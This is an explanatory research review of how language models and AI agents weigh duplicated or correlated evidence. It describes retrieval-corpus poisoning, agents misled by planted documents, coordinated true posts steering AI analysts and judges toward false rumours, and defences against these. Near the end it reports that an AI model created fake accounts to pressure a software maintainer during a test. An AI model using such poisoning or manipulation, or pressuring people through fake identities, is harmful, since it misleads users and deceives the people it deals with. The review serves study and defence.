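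The rule loses some accuracy because it uses each source's earliest report, which may differ from that source's other reports. In the worked example, source B first reports the state as 1. If its report of 0 had arrived first, the rule would have produced 0.5 instead of 0.775. Using the majority view of each source avoids this problem. The researchers calculate that the majority rule's error is 0.019 when reports are independent and 0.005 at a dependence of 0.3, compared with 0.045 and 0.024 for the earliest-report rule.

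An operator who does not know how dependent the reports are could choose the rule with the smallest worst-case error. Across the four levels of dependence, the error never exceeds 0.019 under the majority rule, but it reaches 0.030 if all reports count as independent and 0.045 if only the earliest ones count. However, the researchers did not test whether models follow a majority instruction correctly.

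A gentler, vaguer note said that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source may add something, and that the model should neither over-count nor under-count. It did little harm with any of the four models, but it removed less than a tenth of Haiku's error on copies. The precise rule was effective only where it fitted the evidence.

Shao and colleagues say other work from autumn 2026 points to the same conclusion. They report that in *Copies or Sources?*, by Gao, Li and colleagues, statements about sources could make models give slightly less weight to documents that were in fact distinct. The reduction was equivalent to shrinking the documents' effect on the odds by 4% to 11%. They also list *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, by Liu, Zhou and Wang, which used records that partly copy one another but differ in some details. Keeping only one record from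 each such group would discard details found only in the others.

### Dependence described only in words

In practice, an overseer rarely has an exact figure for the correlation between its sources. So after seeing their main results, Shao and colleagues ran an exploratory version of the experiment without the error rates or the dependence figure. They still told the models how reliable a single report was and which reports shared a source, but described the correlation only as low, moderate, high or very high.

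Opus now matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 worlds and Sol in 435, while both had matched it in all 998 with full information. Even these totals overstate how well the models did, because in 276 of the worlds the reports cancelled out and the starting probability was correct regardless of how dependent the reports were. The lower totals do not necessarily reflect poor reasoning, since the word "moderate" does not specify a number.

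Opus and Sol still discounted shared sources by about the right amount. For moderate dependence, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 and Sol 1.71, close to the exact value of 1.70. For high dependence, they gave 1.36 and 1.23, against an exact value of 1.27. Haiku gave about 2.2 in both cases and Luna about 0.3, so neither responded much to the change from "moderate" to "high".

This version is easier than the problem most overseers face, because the models still knew which reports belonged together. Suppose an overseer thinks three agreeing reports are equally likely to be independent or copies. The correct weight for them is about 1.4 reports, less than the midpoint of two, because their agreement is itself evidence of copying. Copies always agree, while three independent reports of this quality all agree only 32% of the time. None of these experiments tested models on this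 calculation.

### Models that reject an answer and then use it

In the clinical study, GPT-5.5 identified a shared trial in one call but failed to apply that fact in another. According to Shao and colleagues, *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) reports a similar result, that models do not always use the signs of reliability they recognise. Kawada and Kellis found a more extreme gap between checking and using, though their experiments concerned wrong answers rather than shared origins.

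Researchers tested 12 freely downloadable models on logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. Finding a solution is difficult, but anyone can check one by going through the conditions. In one task, the model judged whether a proposed solution was valid. In a separate task, it received the same proposal from a user or a software tool and had to solve the puzzle.

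When they could show their working, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of the invalid proposals. But when they had to solve the puzzles, each of the 12 adopted between 93% and 100% of the invalid proposals it had rejected. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid proposal in the checking task and adopted all of them in the solving task.

A model could reject all the invalid proposals by calling everything invalid, so this figure alone can overstate its skill. But on a test of individual conditions, where guessing would score 50%, 11 models scored between 67% and 100%. So most of them could do at least some of the necessary checking but did not do it when solving the puzzle.

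Letting models write out more reasoning did not help much unless they did so. In related science tasks, ten of the 12 models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens when allowed 4,096. The exception was Gemma 4 31B, which adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply briefly, but 45% when its working was relatively short and 21% when it was longest.

An operator should therefore not assume that an overseer that can check origins will do so when deciding whether to accept a claim. A safer design would run the check separately and give the result to the model that makes the decision. The clinical study offers limited support for this, because GPT-5.5 stopped over-crediting the kidney disease paper once its prompt stated the link between the papers. But the researchers supplied that link and did not test a system that passes on the model's own finding.

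### Exact repeats and claimed sources

Kawada and Kellis also tested how nine models respond to receiving the same answer twice. They used arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and presented a wrong answer such as 137 as a calculator's output or a user's suggestion. A second message supporting the same answer still influenced the models when it was presented differently, but they largely discounted an exact repeat of the first message.

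This result differs from the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, in which printing one user's table twice was enough to overturn the models' preference for a government source. The difference may arise because a repeated calculator message is obviously the same event, while a second table looks like another document. A tendency to discount exact repeats does not help against reworded ones.

The description of the source also mattered, even though the models could not verify it. All nine models adopted wrong arithmetic answers more often when the answers appeared as tool output than when they came from a user. Models were also more likely to adopt an answer when a user wrote "my calculator showed" than "I believe the answer is", typically by about 18 percentage points. In some other subjects, certain models trusted tool output less. If a model favours one kind of source, anyone who can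 write the text can exploit that preference by attributing the text to that source.

### Labels that an adversary can write

The labels in the experiments on shared sources were true. For the clinical papers, the researchers checked trial registrations and publication records before they ran any model. In the artificial worlds, the program that produced the reports also recorded their sources. An adversary who writes several reports would have no reason to label them honestly.

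False source labels would be most dangerous for the models that calculate most accurately. Suppose one person writes six reports that the state is 1 and labels them as coming from two sources, with each report independent and right 65% of the time. A model that trusted the labels and started at a probability of 0.5 would calculate a 0.976 probability that the state is 1. But if the writer would have said the same thing whatever the truth was, the reports contain no evidence about the state, and the probability should stay at 0.5.

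The rule that counts each source once would reduce the answer to 0.775, but only because this adversary claimed two sources. If the adversary labelled the reports as coming from six sources, the rule would count all six and the answer would be 0.976 again. False labels can also weaken honest evidence. If six independent reports agreed but were labelled as copies of a single report, the rule would give 0.65 instead of the correct answer, 0.976.

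Even when labels are accurate, a rule that keeps only the earliest report from each source can be exploited. Shao and colleagues note that someone who controls the order of arrival can choose which report is kept. The majority rule would be harder to exploit this way, since one early report could not outvote the other two.

Kawada and Kellis explain that better reading of the labels cannot solve the problem, because if an adversary can produce exactly the same text as an honest source, no reader can tell from the text which of them wrote it. They recommend having software outside the model check a message authentication code, a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Like a signature, the tag identifies a sender but does not show whether one adversary controls several senders.

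## False passages planted in a search corpus

In the experiments on shared sources, the researchers chose which reports each model read, whereas in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), search software chooses them. An adversary who can add documents to the collection the software searches can therefore influence both which reports the model sees and their content. The collection may be an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, a copy of part of the web, or a company's internal files.

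### How a passage reaches the model

Before anyone asks a question, the software divides the collection into passages. An encoder, usually a small neural network, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and scores every passage against it:

S(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T)

Here f(Q) is the question's vector, g(T) is the passage's vector, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The model receives the question and the k passages with the highest scores. In the experiments below, k is usually five or ten.

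A passage's score measures how well it matches the question, not whether it is true or who wrote it. A large collection offers little protection, because nearly all of its passages are about something else and score low. Suppose the five best genuine passages score 0.80, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.63, and an adversary who expects the question adds three passages that score 0.85. If the model reads the five highest-scoring passages, it reads three planted ones and two genuine ones, even if the collection holds ten million others. Two more planted passages with the same score would push out the remaining genuine ones.

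### Five planted passages among millions

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added false passages to collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. They picked 100 questions for each collection, chose a wrong answer to each question and planted five passages supporting each wrong answer. In the main test, they could not see the collection, the search software or the model. Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. Seven other models of the time, including GPT-4, gave the planted answer to between 88% and 98% of the questions.

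On average, 89% to 100% of the five passages given to the model were planted, so the evidence was almost unanimous and little of it supported the correct answer. These success rates cannot show whether the models gave the false answer because the passages agreed or would have given it after reading the first passage alone.

### One passage instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allowed the attacker only one passage per question, so the attacks could not rely on agreement among planted passages. PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 52% to 83% of questions, depending on the model and the collection. Their own method, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 84% to 98%, and its success rate was similar when the model read 30 passages instead of five.

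When the researchers examined 50 ordinary questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. A single planted passage often competed with only one or two that answered the question, so the models weren't necessarily preferring one false passage to four true ones.

When the model was given additional correct information to read, the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage fell from 69% to 14%, but the two versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded on about 80% of questions. A CorruptRAG passage also states that the correct answer is out of date, which gives the model a reason to discount passages that support that answer. Preferring newer information is often sensible, but the model could not check whether the planted passage was newer.

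These passages were also hard to detect. A language model used as a detector caught 95% of passages containing direct orders to a model, but it flagged only 10% of CorruptRAG passages and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones.

### A document that supplies its own corroboration

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, fabricate agreement within a single document. For each question, the document describes invented events that overturn the accepted answer, then lists authorities, 15 by default, that supposedly endorse the new one. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions against four small models.

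One author invented all 15 endorsements, so they amount to one report. Software that removes duplicate documents would not help, because the endorsements are all in one document.

It is unclear how much the endorsements contributed. Success changed little when the researchers varied the number of authorities from 5 to 25, and they did not test a version with none. They say their results do not establish that the authorities made the models trust the document.

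The collections were also much smaller than in the earlier studies. One held 100 planted documents and only 115 to 127 genuine passages. Planted documents made up 47% of the top-five results, though at most one in each set of five had been written for the question being asked. The model therefore saw fewer genuine passages than it would have with a full collection.

The largest collection, with 9,139 genuine passages, gives a better idea of how often the attack works once a false document reaches the model. Planted documents reached the model for only 66% of questions, yet the attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of questions. This suggests that it succeeded more than nine times in ten when a planted document reached the model.

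### More copies or more kinds of document

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the number of documents separately from the effect of their variety. The researchers used invented events, so models could not answer from memory, and gave each model up to five documents, each supporting the correct answer. The documents were exact copies of one text, paraphrases of it, or separate texts in different genres, such as a news report and a blog post.

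The table shows the percentage of 1,900 questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

Copies and paraphrases made almost no difference, while documents in other genres helped every model. Other genres still helped when no document contained the exact words of the answer. On 252 such questions, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres, but only to 42.9% with five copies.

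However, variety may have made the answer easier to find rather than more believable. None of the documents was false or contradicted another, and the model had instructions to answer from them, so a wrong answer usually meant that it had missed or misread the fact. Genre alone had a large effect on how often this happened. On average, the four models answered correctly 80% of the time when given a single encyclopedia entry and 53% when given a single social media post.

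In the news experiments, judges instead had to decide whether a claim was true, and repetition and varied wording made several of them more likely to accept it. Repetition can therefore affect what models believe, even though copies had only a small effect in this study. The small effect does suggest that an adversary gains more from varied documents than from copies, and a language model can write either at little cost.

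### Agents that do not look further

A research agent can search again and open other pages, so it has a chance to discover that a document is false. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), Shah and Ozgur tested whether agents discover false documents this way. They built four artificial webs with thousands of articles in total and asked agents questions that the true articles could answer. The agents could search and read as much as they liked. In half of the runs, Shah and Ozgur put one false article at the top of the first search results.

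The table shows how often four models were right, and how many searches and page openings they made per question.

| Model | Accuracy, normal search | Accuracy, one false article | Actions, normal search | Actions, one false article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

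GPT-4o averaged little more than one action per question, so it must often have searched once and answered from the titles and short extracts in the results. GPT-5 looked at more material but hardly searched more when a false article was present. Both models remained highly confident in their wrong answers. People answered a small sample of the questions correctly 98% of the time in normal searches and 93% of the time with the false article, so the task was possible.

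All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their instructions did not include checking sources. Shah and Ozgur suspect the models relied on the article because it came first, but did not try placing it lower.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, varied where false documents appeared in the search results of agents that write long reports. They ran two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, on three models each. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own. The agents were misled about equally often whether the false documents came first (66.2%), were spread through the results (65.5%) or came last (64.5%).

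Adding more planted documents after the first also made little difference. With no planted documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. The share that did was 54.7% with one document, 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three, 60.3% with four and 58.3% with five. If the agents had been relying on corroboration, the second and third documents should have raised that share more.

Google's Gemini Deep Research behaved differently. One document misled 27% of its reports and three misled 54%. With more than three, the figure stayed between 50% and 56%. Gemini may have given weight to agreement between the documents, but three documents also gave it three chances to use one of them. If each had an independent 27% chance of misleading the report, three would mislead it 61% of the time even if agreement had no effect.

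The timing of the false documents mattered far more than their number. They misled the agent in 40.5% of reports when they arrived before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived during it, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. So agents do sometimes cross-check. Further research often prevented the error by contradicting the false documents or crowding them out.

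The agents' models could recognise the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search had all judged it misleading, and three of those five powered the agents. Similarly, in the logic puzzles, models adopted answers that they had rejected when asked to check them.

Telling DeerFlow to treat information as unverified until corroborated reduced the share of misled reports from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. On its own, a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced the share to 20–58%. With both measures the range was 15–62%, and one model did worse than with either measure alone. The checking agent searched the same collection, including the planted documents, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

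### False claims that nothing contradicts

An agent that does look further may find nothing to contradict a claim about something invented, because genuine documents rarely mention things that do not exist. Yu, Wang and colleagues studied such claims in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026). They put five honest agents and one fabricator in a group that exchanged messages and searched a small simulated web. The fabricator promoted a claim about an invented product, place or theorem that none of the original web pages mentioned.

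The ten models in the study accepted at most 9.1% of the claims when asked about them directly. After ten rounds with the fabricator, the honest agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Average acceptance across the three messaging arrangements was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5 and 50% for GPT-5.5. These three models are newer than the ones in the Synthetic Web test, and they accepted fewer claims than the open Qwen models, which accepted at least 85%.

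Adding fabricators raised acceptance only slightly, from 84.4% with one to 88.5% with five in groups that ran on the small model Qwen3-8B. But even one fabricator produced multiple articles, since it published a new one every round. Honest agents who accepted the claim also published articles supporting it, which later appeared in other agents' searches. An agent could then find several apparently honest authors who agreed because the same fabricator had convinced them all. Acceptance stayed high even when honest agents did not publish, so it did not depend on this false corroboration.

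Removing the fabricator halfway through hardly changed acceptance of the false claim, because its articles and the agents' memories remained. Contradicting the claim worked better. With no defence, acceptance in the Qwen3-8B groups was 84.4%. A reminder to think independently reduced it only to 79.7%, while adding articles that refuted the claim reduced it to 57.1% and sending every agent a correction reduced it to 27.8%. However, refuting a claim requires someone to already know that it is false.

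### Taking a consensus of the passages

Some defences are designed to limit how much any one passage can influence the answer. RobustRAG, from 2024, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RobustRAG's protection as applying to a known question and a limited number of corrupted passages.

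A simple vote shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose each passage gives one vote and the correct answer leads its nearest rival by g votes before the attack. At worst, each planted passage replaces a vote for the correct answer with a vote for the rival, which reduces the lead by two. The correct answer is certain to win against m planted passages only if

2m < g

If all ten passages support the correct answer, it still wins the vote when planted passages replace four of them. If only six support it and the other four do not address the question, it still wins when planted passages replace two of the six, but not three. Most of the questions that Zhang and colleagues examined had fewer than three relevant passages among five, so the correct answer would lead by at most two votes, and replacing one supporting passage could produce a tie.

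*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that filters the passages before the model answers. A separate encoder processes the question alone, then with each passage, and the software records how each passage changes the encoder's internal state. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds a central point for what remains, using a method that a minority of extreme values cannot move far. Passages far from this point or from their nearest neighbours count as suspect. The model receives no more than half of the passages, rounded up, and answers once.

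Quan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the filter removes every planted passage and keeps half of the retrieved passages. Planted passages must make up less than half of those retrieved, so at most four out of ten. The genuine passages must also produce similar changes in the encoder, and the planted ones must differ enough from every genuine one.

These further conditions are much harder to meet when more passages are planted. In the proof, m planted passages among k can move the central point by at most k/(k − 2m) times the spread of the genuine ones. With ten passages, that factor is 1.25 for one planted passage and 5 for four. An operator cannot check whether the conditions hold for a particular question without knowing which passages are planted.

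In the main tests, one of ten passages was planted. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B against the PoisonedRAG method. Each cell shows the share of correct answers without an attack, then the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Question set | No defence | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78% / 38% | 67% / 6% | 71% / 3% |
| HotpotQA | 76% / 51% | 55% / 23% | 61% / 6% |
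| MS-MARCO | 86% / 32% | 79% / 6% | 72% / 5% |

Both defences blocked most attacks but made the system less accurate when there was no attack. RobustRAG lost the most accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions typically require facts from two articles, which a model that reads one passage at a time cannot combine.

RAGSentinel became much weaker as the number of planted passages grew. In tests with another model, Mistral 7B, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time with one or two planted passages. With about four or more, the attacker's answer appeared more often than the correct one. Four of ten passages is still a minority, as the proof requires, so the proof's other conditions must have failed for many questions.

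### When the planted passages are the majority

In the earlier example, the model reads three planted passages and two genuine ones. If the question is when a bridge opened, the genuine passages might give 1931 and the planted ones 1913. If the model answers from each passage separately and then takes a majority vote, 1913 wins three to two.

A filter like RAGSentinel could make matters worse. It keeps at most three of the five passages, and if the planted ones resemble one another, it is likely to keep those three. The model would then receive three passages that give 1913 and none that gives 1931. Without the filter, it would have received passages with both dates.

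In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the attacker added as many passages as the model read, and most of the passages it read were usually planted. Retrieving more passages helps only if the collection contains more genuine ones on the subject and the attacker does not respond by planting more. Planted passages can be as easy to create as the false identities in a Sybil attack.

Limiting the planted share therefore requires measures outside the passages themselves, such as controlling who can add documents and recording where documents came from. Researchers have paid far less attention to these measures than to the attacks. Of the 135 studies up to April 2026 that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 are mainly about attacks on the collection itself, and only four are mainly about defenses applied to it.

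## Coordinated posts that mislead an AI analyst and its AI judge

The passages planted in the search experiments were false, so a reader could in principle have caught them by checking each one. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which each post is supposed to be true and only the conclusion the posts suggest is false.

### True posts that suggest a false conclusion

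In their scenario, an AI analyst reads a social media feed and summarises events for its users. The attacker wants it to believe a rumour and controls several accounts that look unrelated. He has no access to the analyst's model or instructions. Unlike the colluding outlets in the news experiment, which each asserted the lie, his accounts post only true material and never state the rumour. He can only choose which material to post, how to word it and in what order.

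One rumour was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first person killed in the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. Seven posts reported that he was near the building as the attack began and, later, that he had died. An analyst concluded that he was the first victim, although the attackers had already killed journalists inside. In another case, posts about a siege at a Sydney café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the analyst took this to mean 13 hostages.

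An attacker who selects which posts a reader sees can mislead even a reader who weighs each post sensibly. Suppose posts that fit a rumour are twice as common when the rumour is true as when it is false. If seven posts drawn at random all fit, they multiply the rumour's odds by 2⁷, or 128. But an attacker with more than a thousand posts to choose from can probably find seven that fit whether or not the rumour is true, in which case those seven should not change the odds.

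For their tests, Hu and colleagues adapted PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations about breaking news. Their version, CoPHEME, covers six events and contains 4,950 posts labelled as true or as non-rumours, which served as raw material. The 1,090 target rumours are labelled "false" or "unverified", so some may have been true. Three instances of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, drafted a narrative from the raw material, divided it into posts, and checked the result for accuracy and persuasiveness. The resulting posts were new text, and their accuracy depended on that model's own checks.

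Each analyst first read the feed without knowing the target rumour and reported what it took to be the central claim, with its reasons and its confidence. It then saw the rumour and judged whether it was true. The attack success rate is the share of these judgments that accepted the rumour, with five runs per rumour. Hu and colleagues also counted acceptances with a confidence of at least 0.8, but that confidence rating applied to the analyst's own earlier claim rather than the rumour.

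### Which analysts accepted the rumours

The eight proprietary models accepted 74.4% of the rumours on average, and the six open-weight (freely downloadable) models accepted 70.6%. The 14 models come from four families, not the 14 stated in the paper's abstract. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% |
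| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B (distilled) | 76.8% |

Extra reasoning did not protect the small models from accepting rumours, but the results do not establish Hu and colleagues' broader conclusion that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. The DeepSeek models, which are trained to reason at length, accepted more rumours than Qwen models of the same size. Telling two small models to reason step by step also raised acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours, by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points. But the DeepSeek and Qwen models differ in other ways too, and among the proprietary models the more capable versions accepted fewer rumours.

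The study also lacks a comparison with analysts who read ordinary posts about the same rumours, so it does not show how many of the rumours they would have accepted without an attack. A test on the Charlie Hebdo rumours partly fills this gap. Feeds that one model wrote from a single prompt succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the full procedure, so much of the effect came from how the posts were composed.

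### Five reports from one feed

An organisation might have several analysts read the feed to catch such errors. Hu and colleagues tried two ways of combining five runs of the same model. One was a majority vote, which accepted a rumour if most of the runs did. The other gave the feed and all five reports to a judge, the 14B DeepSeek model. The paper's abstract reports a deception rate of over 60% for these judges. The follow-up by Hu, He and colleagues (2026), *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gives ranges across groups of models of 59.6% to 75.0% for the majority vote and 57.7% to 69.5% for the judge.

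This step matters for oversight because agreement first appears here. No post states the rumour, so the feed contains no corroboration to count. The analysts then state it in their reports, each with its own reasons. They are honest, they have not copied one another, and every post they cite may be true, so a search for copies, liars or false statements would find nothing wrong. But all five reports draw on one feed that one attacker arranged, so an overseer that treated them as independent would be far too confident.

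The votes suggest that the five runs shared their errors. The 14 models accepted about 73% of the rumours on average. If each run had an independent 73% chance of accepting a rumour, a majority would accept it 87% of the time. The actual majority acceptance rates were well below that, as one would expect if the runs tended to accept and reject the same rumours. Dietrich and List's jurors, who all saw the same evidence, also shared their errors.

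The experiment does not show that the reports misled the judge. The judge also read the feed, and the same model had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when it worked as an analyst, so it could have accepted them without the reports. Hu and colleagues argue that a judge will trust several analysts' conclusions more than the raw posts, but they did not compare a judge that saw only the feed with one that also saw the reports. The model accepted fewer rumours as a judge than as an analyst, so the reports may even have helped a little.

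### Looking for a post that establishes the claim

The follow-up tests a monitor for this kind of attack. GPT-4.1-mini labels each post by whether it would establish a claim by itself or only makes it plausible. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote the claim but none establishes it. In one example, posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers suggest that an airport has closed, while a post quoting an official closure notice would establish it.

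The alarm flagged 91.1% of 158 attack feeds and 4.4% of feeds of ordinary posts about the same events in chronological order. When the researchers passed the warning to four small models and let them answer "uncertain", the accuracy of the models' decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

These gains look less impressive beside a model that never accepts any claim. Such a model would have scored 66.4%, because the test contained 158 rumours and 80 true claims and counted "uncertain" as correct for a rumour. With the monitor's help, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on a version with fictional names, and each did worse with the real names. The monitor found an establishing post in only 38.8% of the feeds built for true claims, so it risks casting doubt on many true conclusions, especially those that follow from several posts together.

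### Fabricated evidence and the 93% increase

For *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims, write three short pieces of invented evidence for each, and then criticise and rewrite that evidence over several rounds. Six models rated their belief in each claim on a scale from 1 to 5, and one of them was tested both with and without reasoning.

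The models mostly rejected the bare claims, giving them an average score of 1.8. With evidence from the third round of rewriting, the average was 3.4. Wan and colleagues report a 93.0% increase, which is the average percentage rise in a claim's score compared with the same claim without evidence. It does not mean that the models believed 93% more of the claims. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the average would go from 0.8 to 2.4, an increase of nearly 200%.

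A clearer measure is how often a model rated a false claim above 3. For the claims that were hardest to recognise as false, GPT-5 did so 5% of the time without evidence and 74% of the time with it. Some increase was reasonable, because the prompt asked the models to judge claims on the evidence provided and they could not look anything up. In the logic puzzles, by contrast, models were given no new reason to believe the answers they had rejected, but adopted them anyway.

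Agreement among the three pieces of evidence explains little of the rise. The first drafts also consisted of three comments hinting that the claim was true, but they left the average score at 1.9. Rewriting made the evidence longer and more specific, and the share of items naming one of five major news organisations rose from 0.8% to 26.5%. One rewritten item raised GPT-5's score by 85.4%, and further items added less. The models' main mistake was therefore trusting a single report that looked well sourced.

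The comparison here isolates the effect of reasoning better than the one in *Lying with Truths* because it uses the same model with reasoning on and off. When Qwen-turbo was given the rewritten evidence, its average score was 3.6 with reasoning and 3.0 without, but its scores for the bare claims were slightly lower with reasoning.

Wan and colleagues also had another model attach a warning about the intent behind each piece of evidence. Warnings from GPT-4.1 reduced belief scores by an average of 31.8%. However, the model was told to write a warning whenever the evidence implied that the claim was true, which genuine evidence also does. All the claims in the test were false, so it could not measure how much the warnings would reduce belief in true claims.

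### One-sided sets of ordinary documents

An attacker may be able to steer an agent's decisions just by choosing what it reads, without inventing or rearranging anything. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) had a model write short arguments for office work and for remote work. Agents read a selection of these and then made six company decisions, such as where to hire, each with office-centred, hybrid and remote-centred options. These questions have no correct answer, so a changed decision is not in itself a mistake, but it is a concern that whoever selects the documents can change it.

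In the audit, an agent reads five documents that favour one side and, in a separate run, five that favour the other. The difference between its decisions measures how easily the choice of documents sways it. Usman used this difference to predict what would happen with 45 other documents. Across 18 combinations of three open-weight models and six decisions, the rank correlation between the effect in the audit and the effect with the larger sets was 0.855, where 1 would mean that both put the combinations in the same order. The audit is useful for finding weak spots, but it missed four of the 13 combinations in which the larger sets had a substantial effect.

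A high rank correlation does not mean that the effects grow with the number of documents. Across seven open-weight models, the average effect was 0.42 of a step between neighbouring options with five documents and 0.48 with 45. Usman also tested three GPT-5.6 versions of OpenAI's Codex agent. Their rank correlation was even higher, at 0.951, but none of the effects with 45 documents was statistically significant. For the Luna version, the average effect fell from 0.68 of a step with five documents to 0.17 with 45. This fall could be due to growing suspicion of one-sided evidence or to the agent's instructions or software, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

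Usman tested the effects of selecting and ordering documents separately. In a susceptible model, choosing one-sided documents shifted its decisions, but rearranging the same documents did not. A warning that an untrusted system had chosen the documents and might have overrepresented one view reduced the effect by only 0.025 of a step on average across the seven open-weight models.

### Many accounts or just more posts

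None of these experiments varied the number of apparent sources while keeping the content fixed. Hu and colleagues spread the posts over different accounts but never showed an analyst the same posts under a single name. Their "single-agent" condition changed how many models produced the posts, not how many accounts published them. They also compared feeds of different lengths and found that the attack worked best with 11 to 15 posts, but the content differed between lengths. In the other two studies, each additional item also added new text. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much the false accounts contributed to the attack, if anything.

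There is better evidence about the influence of individual posts. In the follow-up, Hu and colleagues took 223 attack feeds that had already succeeded against another model. They removed the post in each feed that most increased belief when shown alone. This reversed an acceptance in 15.5% of the feeds on average across six small models, compared with 4.8% when they removed a different post at random. Adding such posts to ordinary feeds did not consistently increase belief, so their effect depended on the posts around them.

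Newer models have superseded all those tested here. The most recent were Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Lying with Truths*, GPT-5 in *The Facade of Truth* and GPT-5.6 in Usman's audit. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the fewest rumours of the 14 analysts, and the Codex agents resisted the larger one-sided sets, so current models may do better against both kinds of selection. There is less reason to expect improvement against fabricated evidence, because on the false claims that were hardest to recognise, GPT-5's average score was 3.9, barely below the 4.1 of the much older GPT-3.5-turbo.

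## Fake local newspapers cited by ChatGPT

On 30 October 2026, four days before the US midterm elections, the public broadcaster NPR reported that ChatGPT had cited a network of websites made to look like local newspapers. NPR had asked ChatGPT about close races for the House of Representatives. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes the investigation in detail.

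One of NPR's questions was which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first because he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon claims to report on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann.

Ten such sites each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. A second site for each candidate published opinion articles urging people to vote for them. The digital security firm VisionHeight identified the ten sites as part of a group of 37. The others promoted other candidates for federal, state and local office, most of them Democrats, and some candidates for nonpartisan posts such as judgeships.

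NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on 22 and 23 October, asking each question once. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its 37 answers: a fake local newspaper in 17 and state-level sites in the other two. NPR chose the questions, so these figures do not show how often voters would see the sites.

### Who runs the sites

NPR could not find out who runs the sites, but one person or firm almost certainly registered them all. VisionHeight and Andreas Sjöstedt, a forensics specialist who had no part in VisionHeight's research, gathered registration and certificate data. All 37 sites were set up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes, which unrelated owners would hardly do by chance. But a contractor can register sites for several clients, so the data does not show who paid for the sites or who decided what they would publish.

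JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona candidate the network promoted, told NPR that she was not behind the sites and did not know who was. The Democratic Party's campaign committee for House races also denied involvement. McCann and three Democratic super PACs (political groups that can raise unlimited money) did not respond.

VisionHeight suspects the operator used AI to write some of the articles, because they appeared in large batches. An AI can also pose as several people itself. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that, during a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

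The registration times are a useful clue because they don't depend on the sites' content. An overseer that compared only the articles would have found ten papers from different places with stories about different people. But an operator who expected this check could register the sites over several months with little extra effort.

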